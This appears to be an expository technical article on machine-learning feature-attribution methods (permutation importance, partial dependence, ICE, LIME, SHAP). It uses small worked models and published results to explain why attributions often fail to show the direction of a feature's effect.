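# The limits of feature-attribution methods: direction, unrealistic inputs and the choice of neighbourhood

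## What do importance scores, partial dependence plots and local explanations compute?

Feature-attribution methods describe how a machine-learning model uses its inputs, which are called features. For example, a model might use a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict the probability that the patient has heart disease. An attribution method produces a number, or sometimes a curve, for each feature to express its part in a prediction or in the model's accuracy. The trained model is a fixed function $f$ from a vector of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a prediction $f(x)$.

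Some models can be interpreted directly from their parameters. In a linear model, each feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction when that feature rises by one unit. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks have no parameters that a person can read this way. But they often predict better, which Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, give as the main reason why industry and academia have moved towards them. The methods below are model-agnostic, meaning that they treat $f$ as a black box, so anyone who can feed it inputs and read its outputs can use them. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for separating explanation from model in this way, and adds that a designer who understands a model's predictions is better placed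 to improve or replace it.

A model with high test accuracy can still have serious faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not carry over to other text. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays, and a risk model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of complications because it did not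 account for the aggressive care they usually receive.

A clinician who wants to know which variables matter most to a model needs a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. To learn why a patient got a particular prediction, the clinician needs a local explanation, which concerns only that prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given prediction, and vice versa.

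A model small enough to check by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Take $f = 3a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let the true outcome $y$ equal $f$ exactly, so that the model makes no errors. There are four equally common cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | $f = 3a - 2b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average prediction is 0.5.

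### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global score for each feature. The procedure is short. Measure the model's error on a set of cases. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the cases and leave every other column alone. Run the same model, without retraining, on the altered data and measure the error again. The importance of $j$ is the rise:

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

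Here $L$ is the loss, which measures the error for one case, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by a shuffled one. In practice, analysts repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced permutation importance to examine a kind of model he called "impenetrable". For each tree, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the cases left out of that tree's training, and he reported the percentage rise in misclassification. In one dataset, the task was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest built on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest built on all 16.

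The two tests do not always agree. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second in importance after variable 2. Yet a forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 only reduced it to 29.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. The fitted forest uses both, so shuffling either one increases its error, but a new forest can do nearly as well without variable 8. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) later defined permutation importance for any prediction model and called it "model reliance", which describes one fitted model. The paper distinguished this from "algorithm reliance", the change in loss after removing a variable and training again.

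In the example, a shuffled value of $a$ differs from the original half the time. When it differs, the prediction is off by 3 and the squared error is 9, so the average rise is 4.5. For $b$, the prediction is off by 2 half the time, so the average rise is $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a general result for linear models fitted by least squares. Divided by the number of cases, their expected importance for a feature is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has variance ¼, so the formula gives $2 \times 9 \times \tfrac14 = 4.5$ for $a$, as before.

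The scores also depend on the loss. Squared error makes feature $a$ look more than twice as important as $b$, but with absolute error the scores would be 1.5 and 1, so $a$ would look only one and a half times as important.

### Partial dependence plots and ICE curves

A partial dependence plot keeps the model's output and ignores its error. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed it alongside the gradient boosting machine, a method that builds a model by adding many small trees in sequence, but he noted that it works for any black-box predictor. To draw the plot for feature $j$, pick a value $v$ and write it into every case in the dataset. Average the model's predictions for the altered cases. Then move to the next value of $v$ and do it again:

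$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

The symbol $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the features of case $i$ except $j$. These features keep their observed values, even if those values never occur together with $v$.

Setting $a$ to 0 in all four example cases gives predictions of 0 when $b$ is 0 and −2 when $b$ is 1, with an average of −1. Setting $a$ to 1 gives 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The curve therefore rises by 3, which is the coefficient of $a$. The same steps for $b$ give averages of 1.5 and −0.5, so its curve has a slope of −2.

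The shape of the model's curve in $v$ can change with the values of the other features. Friedman considered the average a useful summary if the shape changes little. The average captures the form of the relationship completely if the feature enters the model as a separate added term, or as a separate factor multiplied by a function of the other features. As a check, he suggested plotting the unaveraged curves for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the average.

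Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned that kind of check into a plot in its own right. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the unaveraged curve for one case:

$$ICE_{i,j}(v) = f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

An ICE plot draws one such line for every case, or for a random selection when there are too many to see. The partial dependence plot is the average of all the lines. When the feature does not interact with the others, the lines have the same shape and differ only in height. For example, with $3a - 2b$, as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the line for cases with $b = 0$ runs from 0 to 3 and the line for cases with $b = 1$ runs from −2 to 1, so both have a slope of 3. Goldstein and colleagues also offer a centred version, which subtracts each line's starting value so that differences in shape stand out. In this example, the centred lines coincide.

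ICE curves can be classed as local or global. Molnar and colleagues call them local because each line belongs to one case. Padmanabhan and colleagues group them with the global methods because a reader normally looks at all the lines together. Both classifications are reasonable and differ only in whether one reads a single line or the whole plot.

### Local surrogates and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple near one case. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a small model $g$ that imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of the case $x$ and presents $g$ as the explanation. Such a model is called a local surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely its predictions match those of $f$ in that neighbourhood.

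The first step is to describe the case in terms that a person can follow. For text this is a list of words, each present or absent. For images it is a set of patches of similar pixels, each either left alone or greyed out. LIME then makes altered copies of the case by removing random subsets of these components, and runs the model on each copy. Every copy gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

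$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls, and so what counts as nearby. Last comes a weighted regression, which looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ is the present-or-absent description of the copy $z$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates. In the original paper it is a hard limit on the number of components that may appear, say ten words. The algorithm meets the limit by first selecting the components with the Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fitting their weights by least squares. The weights of $g$ are the attributions. With 5,000 samples and a forest of 1,000 trees, the whole calculation took under three seconds on a laptop.

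To explain the case $(1,1)$ in the example, let "absent" mean 0. The possible copies are then the same four cases as before. With straight-line distance and $\sigma = 1$, the case itself has weight 1, the two cases that differ in one feature have weight 0.37, and $(0,0)$ has weight 0.14. A linear surrogate with an intercept and no penalty recovers the coefficients 3 and −2. The weights don't affect this result, because $3a - 2b$ is linear and fits all four points exactly. A penalty that limited the surrogate to one component would change the result, because LIME would have to leave out either $a$ or $b$.

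Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways the fit can fail. First, the chosen components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no set of patches can explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Second, if $f$ curves sharply even close to $x$, no sparse linear model will approximate it faithfully there. They note that one can estimate the quality of the fit on the sampled copies and report it with the explanation.

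### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. When they are used to explain a prediction, the features are the members, and they divide the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction. Researchers had already used Shapley values this way when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped those methods with LIME and several others under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one has chosen how to represent a missing feature, only one additive attribution has three properties they considered desirable. Two of these are that the attributions and the average prediction add up to the prediction for the case, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model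 changes so that the feature contributes more.

The calculation needs a rule for what the model predicts when some features are unknown. Write $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ have their values from the case. With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. With everything known, $v$ is $f(x)$. Now reveal the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment it comes in. A feature's credit can depend on which others came before it, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

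$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

For the case $(1,1)$, the two features can be revealed in two orders. The expected prediction starts at 0.5. If $a = 1$ is revealed first, it rises to $3 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, a change of +1.5, and revealing $b = 1$ then lowers it to 1, a change of −1. If $b$ is revealed first, the expected prediction falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and revealing $a$ then raises it to 1. Each feature produces the same change in both orders, so the SHAP values are 1.5 for $a$ and −1 for $b$.

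The Shapley values sum to 0.5, the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 0.5. In any order, the steps lead from the average prediction to $f(x)$, so they always total $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, and averaging over orders doesn't change that total. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. The 5-point difference might consist of +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

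For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for computing SHAP values, which is to multiply each feature's coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. This gives $3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.5$ for $a$ and $-2 \times (1 - 0.5) = -1$ for $b$. The printed formula uses the model's intercept, which is 0 here, as the starting value, but the sum would then be 0.5, which doesn't equal the prediction. The starting value has to be the average prediction, as in the paper's own definition of SHAP. The SHAP value of 1.5 for $a$ differs from the partial dependence slope of 3 because the slope compares $a = 1$ with $a = 0$, while the SHAP value compares $a = 1$ with the average $a$ of 0.5.

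Exact calculation quickly becomes slow as features are added, because each one doubles the number of subsets. Padmanabhan and colleagues use heart-disease data with 11 features, which gives 2,048 subsets, each with an expectation to estimate. Most software therefore samples orders or subsets, or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

### One recipe and three choices

Side by side, the results for the example look like this:

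| Method | Describes | $a$ | $b$ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | whole model | 4.5 | 2 | rise in mean squared error |
| PDP slope | whole model | 3 | −2 | change in the average prediction |
| ICE slope | one case | 3 | −2 | change in that case's prediction |
| LIME at (1,1) | one case | 3 | −2 | coefficient of the surrogate |
| SHAP at (1,1) | one case | 1.5 | −1 | share of the gap from the average prediction |

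These procedures all change some inputs, run the model on the changed inputs, and summarise the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 such methods, including permutation tests, LIME and SHAP. It describes each one by how it removes features, what model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Recombining these parts produced more than 60 new methods, which suggests that many of the named techniques are combinations of interchangeable components.

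One difference between the methods is what they measure. Permutation importance measures the change in error, and the other methods measure some change in the prediction. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features unrelated to the target, with so little data that it overfitted. On fresh test data, permutation importance was correctly about zero for every feature, since none of them helped the model to predict the target. SHAP values showed that the model still used them. The methods also differ in whether they average their results. A partial dependence plot shows the average of the lines that an ICE plot shows separately.

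Methods also differ in how they choose replacement values. Shuffling gives a case another case's value of one feature, regardless of its other features. This is called marginal sampling. A partial dependence plot also ignores the other features when it writes the same value into every row. Conditional sampling, by contrast, draws a value that fits the features left in place. Friedman considered conditional averaging for his plots but rejected it because the curve would then reflect associations between features as well as the model's dependence on the plotted feature. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but several of their approximations assume independent features, which makes the draws marginal. Marginal draws can produce combinations that never occur in the data, and the model must then extrapolate.

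The third choice is which points to use and how much weight to give them. Permutation importance and partial dependence plots weight every case in the dataset equally. LIME gives most weight to points near one case. SHAP explains one case relative to a baseline, here the whole population, and a different baseline would give different values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices across the local methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want studies to report these choices with the scores.

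None of these problems arises in the example, and every number in the table follows from the coefficients 3 and −2. This is partly because $a$ and $b$ are independent. All four combinations of their values occur, so no method runs the model on an unrealistic input. Drawing $b$ without regard to $a$ also gives the same distribution as drawing it conditional on $a$. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional versions of the "missing feature" rule agree only when the features are independent.

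The agreement also depends on the model being linear, which makes the effect of $a$ the same for every value of $b$. If we replace the model with the product $ab$ and keep everything else the same, the methods no longer agree. At $(1,1)$ the SHAP value of $a$ is 0.375. LIME gives $a$ a weight of 0.73 with a kernel width of 1, and the weight changes with the width. The partial dependence plot for $a$ has a slope of 0.5, which matches no case in the data, because the slope is 0 for the two cases where $b$ is 0 and 1 for the two where $b$ is 1.

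## What do attributions say about the direction of an effect?

A doctor who learns that a heart-disease model relies on age will usually want to know whether the model predicts more or less risk for older patients. Permutation importance and the usual global summary of SHAP values don't show this because they have no sign. Other attributions have a sign, but it often refers to something other than the effect of raising the feature.

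### Scores without a sign

Permutation importance measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled, and the error rises whether shuffling pushes predictions up or down. Hooker and Mentch's formula for linear models squares the coefficient, which removes the sign. In the earlier example, $3a - 2b$ with $a$ and $b$ each 0 or 1, feature $a$ scored 4.5. If the model and the outcome were both $-3a - 2b$, $a$ would still score 4.5, although raising it would now lower the prediction. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also derives that, for linear regression with squared error and correct fitted coefficients, the importance depends only on the coefficient's magnitude and the feature's variance.

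Analysts often turn SHAP values into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values over $m$ cases:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for case $i$. In $3a - 2b$, the SHAP value of $a$ is 1.5 when $a = 1$ and −1.5 when $a = 0$, so its score is 1.5. If the first term is $-3a$, the two values swap and the score stays the same. Averaging the signed values wouldn't show the direction either. With independent features, they average to zero over the baseline population, because each one measures a departure from that population's average.

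Both scores are adequate for deciding which features to look at first, but a reader who guesses the direction of an effect from general knowledge can get it wrong. The risk model described earlier predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. A ranking could put asthma near the top, and most doctors would assume that asthma raised the predicted risk.

### Averages that cancel

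The slope of a partial dependence plot can show the direction of a feature's effect, but only on average, so opposite effects in different cases can cancel out.

In the model $f = ab$, $a$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $b$ is −1 or +1 with equal chance, independently of $a$. Setting $a$ to $v$ in every case gives a prediction of $v$ when $b = 1$ and $-v$ when $b = -1$. The average prediction is 0 for every $v$, so a plot of it against $v$ is flat and the model appears to ignore $a$.

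Permutation importance gives a very different impression. If the model initially makes no errors, shuffling $a$ raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of $a$, which is $2 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. The outcome's variance is only $\tfrac13$, so after the shuffle the model does worse than a constant guess of 0.

The ICE curves resolve the conflict by showing a line with slope +1 for each case with $b = 1$ and a line with slope −1 for each case with $b = -1$, so the plot is a cross. Goldstein and colleagues also offer a visual test of whether a feature's effect is additive, meaning that it doesn't depend on the other features.

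Complete cancellation is easy to spot if you compare the flat curve with an importance score, but partial cancellation is harder to spot. If $b$ were +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, the average curve would have a slope of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. It would look like a fairly weak positive effect, even though the slope for each individual case would be either 1 or −1.

An ICE plot also does not show which other feature causes the difference. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) addresses this by combining plots. It trains a gradient boosting machine on simulated data with a known interaction between two features. The ICE curves diverge from the partial dependence curve, which often means that the partial dependence curve is averaging away an interaction. A surrogate decision tree, fitted to imitate the model, then confirms the known interaction and points to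 others that involve two further features over part of the range.

### Important features with no single direction

A feature can have no overall direction even when there is no cancellation between cases. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *ϕ-Table* that a feature can rank first by mean absolute SHAP value and have a linear coefficient of exactly zero. Their proof uses a model that responds symmetrically to one feature.

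A numerical example is the model $f = 3x_1^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 - 1$, and that of $x_2$ is $x_2$. Their mean absolute values are 0.77 and 0.5, so $x_1$ ranks first. But a straight-line fit to the model's predictions gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0, because the prediction falls as $x_1$ goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as it goes from 0 to 1. A partial dependence plot would show this U shape, which a single plus or minus sign cannot describe.

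Kim and colleagues propose the φ-table, which reports a feature's direction separately from its importance. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and use them to fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, with every variable on the same scale. The table lists each feature's SHAP score, its regression coefficient and the coefficient's confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the feature has no clear direction. The table also gives the regression's fidelity (the share of the variation in the model's predictions that it reproduces) and a measure of how much the coefficients change across resamples of the cases.

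They first tried it on synthetic data with eight features whose roles they knew. Two had linear effects, one had a symmetric effect, two acted only through an interaction, and the others were a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture and noise. The regression recovered the signs of the two linear features in all 100 repetitions. About 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction, partly because most of the features were designed to be important or redundant without having a direction.

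Their results on real data are a better guide to practice. Kim and colleagues trained random forests on seven public regression datasets, 20 times each. These are the shares of top-ranked features whose confidence interval included zero:

| Dataset | No clear direction | Fidelity of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 36% | 0.40 |
| Air Quality | 19% | 0.96 |
| California Housing | 12% | 0.80 |
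| Energy Efficiency | 12% | 0.93 |
| Concrete Compressive Strength | 2% | 0.61 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 0% | 0.64 |
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0% | 0.98 |

So the problem ranges from absent to serious, depending on the data. Even the low percentages need care, because a clear coefficient doesn't mean the effect has the same direction in every case. In the 70/30 version of $ab$, a regression on a reasonably large sample would give $a$ a clearly positive coefficient, so $a$ would count in the table as a feature with a direction. The intervals also shrink as more cases are explained, so a weak average slope that looks ambiguous in a small sample can count as clear in a larger one. Kim and colleagues also caution that the intervals don't account for having first chosen the features by SHAP rank.

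Most of the coefficients for California Housing looked clear, but they were the least stable of the seven datasets under resampling. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced the real prices with a response they had generated, and the regression on this dataset matched the sign of the reference coefficient only 75% of the time.

### What the sign of a SHAP value refers to

The sign of a SHAP value for a single case shows whether the feature's current value raises or lowers the prediction relative to the average, not how the prediction would change if the feature increased. In $3a - 2b$, where $a$ averages 0.5, a case with $a = 0$ has a SHAP value of $3 \times (0 - 0.5) = -1.5$ for $a$. The value is negative because the model predicts less at $a = 0$ than at the average $a$, but raising $a$ to 1 would raise the prediction by 3.

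The same happens in any linear model with independent features. A reader who takes the sign of a feature's attribution as the direction of its effect will be wrong for every case where the feature is below its mean.

Changing the baseline can change the sign of an attribution even when the model and the case stay fixed. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with $g = x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$. The slope in $x_2$ is −8, so a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the score. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the SHAP value of $x_2$ is $-16 + 13 = -3$. If the population ranges from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is $-16 + 28 = 12$. Someone who relied on the sign would get opposite advice depending on which population was used.

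For the product $ab$, with $a$ between −1 and 1 and $b$ equal to ±1, the SHAP value of $a$ is $ab/2$. All four combinations of signs occur:

| $a$ | $b$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $a$ | Slope in $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could mislead a doctor. A model predicts chronic heart disease, and for a 43-year-old patient the SHAP value of age is −0.22. The doctor might infer that similar patients have similar values. One can check this with a SHAP dependence plot, which plots the SHAP value of age against age for many patients. In the paper's data, most patients around 43 have values between about −0.3 and −0.1, so the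 inference holds. But for another model, the paper shows a patient whose 50 nearest neighbours have both positive and negative values, even at nearly the same age.

The values in the plot rise with age and reach zero at about 53, so the doctor may also conclude that this patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general. Günther and colleagues give a counterexample to both conclusions. In a tidy-looking dependence plot for one patient and the patient's neighbours, the SHAP values for age increased with age. But when they raised only that patient's age and ran the model again, the prediction fell.

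This can happen because the prediction is the average plus the SHAP values of all the features, and the plot shows only one of them. Changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. In the same neighbourhood, the SHAP value for exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion) varied between 0.3 and 0.5 among patients who had it, so it depended on something else about them, possibly their age. For a simpler example, suppose the prediction is the product $ab$, and the SHAP values of $a$ and $b$ are both $ab/2$. When $b = 1$, increasing $a$ raises each SHAP value at a rate of ½, so the prediction rises at a rate of 1.

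### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem in these examples is general for attribution methods with two properties, which the paper calls completeness and linearity.

A method is complete if its attributions for a case $x$ add up as SHAP values do, here with a baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

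It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. For such a model the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f_j(X_j)$$

SHAP with marginal sampling, the version most software uses, has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect something similar to hold for conditional sampling but leave the proof to future work. Integrated Gradients also has both properties under mild smoothness conditions. It averages the model's slope in each feature along a straight line from a baseline case to the case explained, then multiplies each average by the difference in that feature between the two cases.

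Now suppose that a user wants to know how the prediction changes when feature $j$ moves up or down by at most $\delta$. There are two candidate behaviours, say "rises" and "falls", and the user must choose between them from the attributions alone. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. Feature $j$ can take every value within $\delta$ of its current one and some values beyond, and the baseline gives positive probability to values just beyond that neighbourhood. With the training data as baseline, a single training case there is enough.
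2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, a very common kind, satisfy this at moderate size when the candidate behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

Call the user's sensitivity the chance of answering "falls" when the model falls, and the specificity the chance of answering "rises" when it rises, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem is that, for any way of deciding from the attributions,

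$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a specificity and sensitivity of ½ each and already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on the formula for $\phi_j$ having two terms, one that depends on the model at the case itself and one that depends on the model's average over the baseline. Changing the model outside the neighbourhood can move the second term to any value without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

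In a small example, a model $f$ has one feature, the case is at $x = 0$ with a neighbourhood of ±0.1, and the only baseline case is at $x = 1$. The attribution is $f(0) - f(1)$. One model rises from 0 to 0.1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.1, then falls to 0 at $x = 1$. Another falls from 0 to −0.1 over the same interval, then rises to 0 at $x = 1$. Both have an attribution of 0, so no rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart, although one rises at the case and the other falls. Changing the value of both models at $x = 1$ by the same amount could give them any other shared attribution.

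The same construction also applies to whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. By the theorem, a feature with a value of zero can still have a large local effect. The gradient, the model's slope at the case, doesn't have this problem for small enough changes because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

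### How often does the sign mislead?

The theorem is about the worst model in a class, but a user with one particular model may care more about the typical case. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family, $f(x) = cx^n - x$, where $n \geq 2$ is fixed and $c$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a baseline on which $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1, they state that any complete and linear attribution has a different sign from the slope in 25 to 50% of these models.

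The calculation is short enough to check. The slope at 1 is $nc - 1$, which is positive when $c > 1/n$. By completeness, the attribution is

$$c\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n\big) - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}X\big)$$

The printed proof has 1 in place of the last bracket, which is correct only if the baseline has a mean of zero. In that case the attribution is positive when $c$ exceeds $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n)$, a threshold above 2. The signs therefore disagree whenever $c$ lies between ½ and 2, so the probability that they disagree is at least 29%.

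The result can fail when the baseline's mean is not zero, and how often the signs disagree depends heavily on where the baseline lies. Take $n = 2$. If the baseline consists of −0.87 and 0.87 in equal numbers, the signs disagree for about 31% of models. If every baseline value is 0.87, $x^2$ has the same average of 0.76, but the signs disagree for only about 1%. Every reference value is then a little below the case, so the attribution is close to a small step multiplied by the slope.

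Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, in experiments dating from the paper's first posting in December 2022. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three standard image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range above and below its original value, and recorded the model's outputs. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten pixels.

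Bilodeau and colleagues tested the attribution methods on two tasks. The recourse task was to identify whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and they took the answer to be "yes" when the attribution exceeded a threshold. The other task was to find the features to which the output was especially sensitive, using the attribution's magnitude as evidence. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, where random guessing gives a diagonal line.

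SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. The comparison methods, which were gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case), did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on many others. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to be informative. They found similar results when they moved the features by anything from 1% to 50% of their range.

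SHAP would fail the recourse task even on a model where its values determine the answer, which is a reason to discount part of its poor result. Consider a linear model in which some features have a coefficient of 2 and others of −2. Each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. If the feature values are spread symmetrically around the mean, positive and negative coefficients produce the same mix of SHAP values, and a threshold on those values does no better than chance. Yet dividing each SHAP value by the distance from the mean would recover every coefficient exactly.

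The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues ran it with two baselines, one setting every feature to its mean and the other to its minimum, and the mean baseline generally did worse. On a linear model, a minimum baseline makes every distance positive, so the attribution has the same sign as the coefficient. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because the theorem covers every decision rule that uses the attributions, including one that divides by the distance.

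The image results are also narrow in scope. People usually look at an attribution map to see which region of a picture mattered, and a method could identify that region correctly while failing to predict the effect of a 10% change in one pixel.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for internal features of a language model with the measured effects of those features. Values calculated case by case predicted the direction of effects better than global values, but their advantage in predicting importance disappeared once the comparison controlled for how active each feature was. The paper covers one model and one task, and its experiment differs from that of Bilodeau and colleagues, so it doesn't settle how general their results are. Its results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that a method can do well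 on importance and badly on direction, or the reverse.

### When SHAP does recover direction

The theorem allows a model to behave in almost any way outside the neighbourhood. Someone who knows more about the model can rule out most of the troublesome behaviours.

The clearest case is an additive model, where each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so the points in a dependence plot lie on a single curve. The difference in SHAP value between two points equals the change in the prediction when the feature moves from one value to the other. For $3a - 2b$, the SHAP values for $a$ are −1.5 and 1.5, and their difference of 3 is the true effect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the user now has attributions for several cases and knows that the model is additive.

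Few complex models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive among similar cases. Günther and colleagues prove a bound based on how much each feature's SHAP values vary among cases in a chosen region that have the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, an additive model can reproduce $f$ in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

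The condition is demanding. With 11 features and SHAP values that typically scatter by 0.01 around their curves, the bound on the root mean squared error is $11 \times 0.01 = 0.11$. That would be a large error for a predicted probability, although the actual error may be much smaller. The condition also applies to all the features together, so a narrow curve for age is not enough if the values for angina are scattered. Günther and colleagues therefore propose printing, next to the SHAP values, the range of changes in the prediction that result from actually varying the feature.

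### Attributions designed to show direction

Some researchers have instead changed the method so that its output includes a direction. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, consider a loan applicant whom a model has rejected. Standard SHAP compares this applicant with the whole training set, which includes people in very different circumstances. It may give the applicant's income a favourable value because that income is above average, even though raising it would be the easiest way to get the loan.

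Their method, CF-SHAP, uses counterfactuals as the baseline. A counterfactual is a case close to the applicant's that gets the other decision, and in their experiments these were the 100 most similar training cases that the model accepted. The SHAP values then show which differences between the applicant and similar accepted applicants contributed to the rejection. Since a SHAP value still doesn't show which way to move a feature, CF-SHAP adds a "derived trend" for each one:

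$$\tau_j = \text{sign}\big(\text{average of feature } j \text{ among the counterfactuals} - x_j\big)$$

A trend of +1 means that the accepted cases have a higher value for the feature on average, so the applicant should raise it. Albini and colleagues show two applicants with similar SHAP values for the same feature, but one has to raise the feature to be accepted and the other has to lower it. The feature's trend correctly differs between the two applicants.

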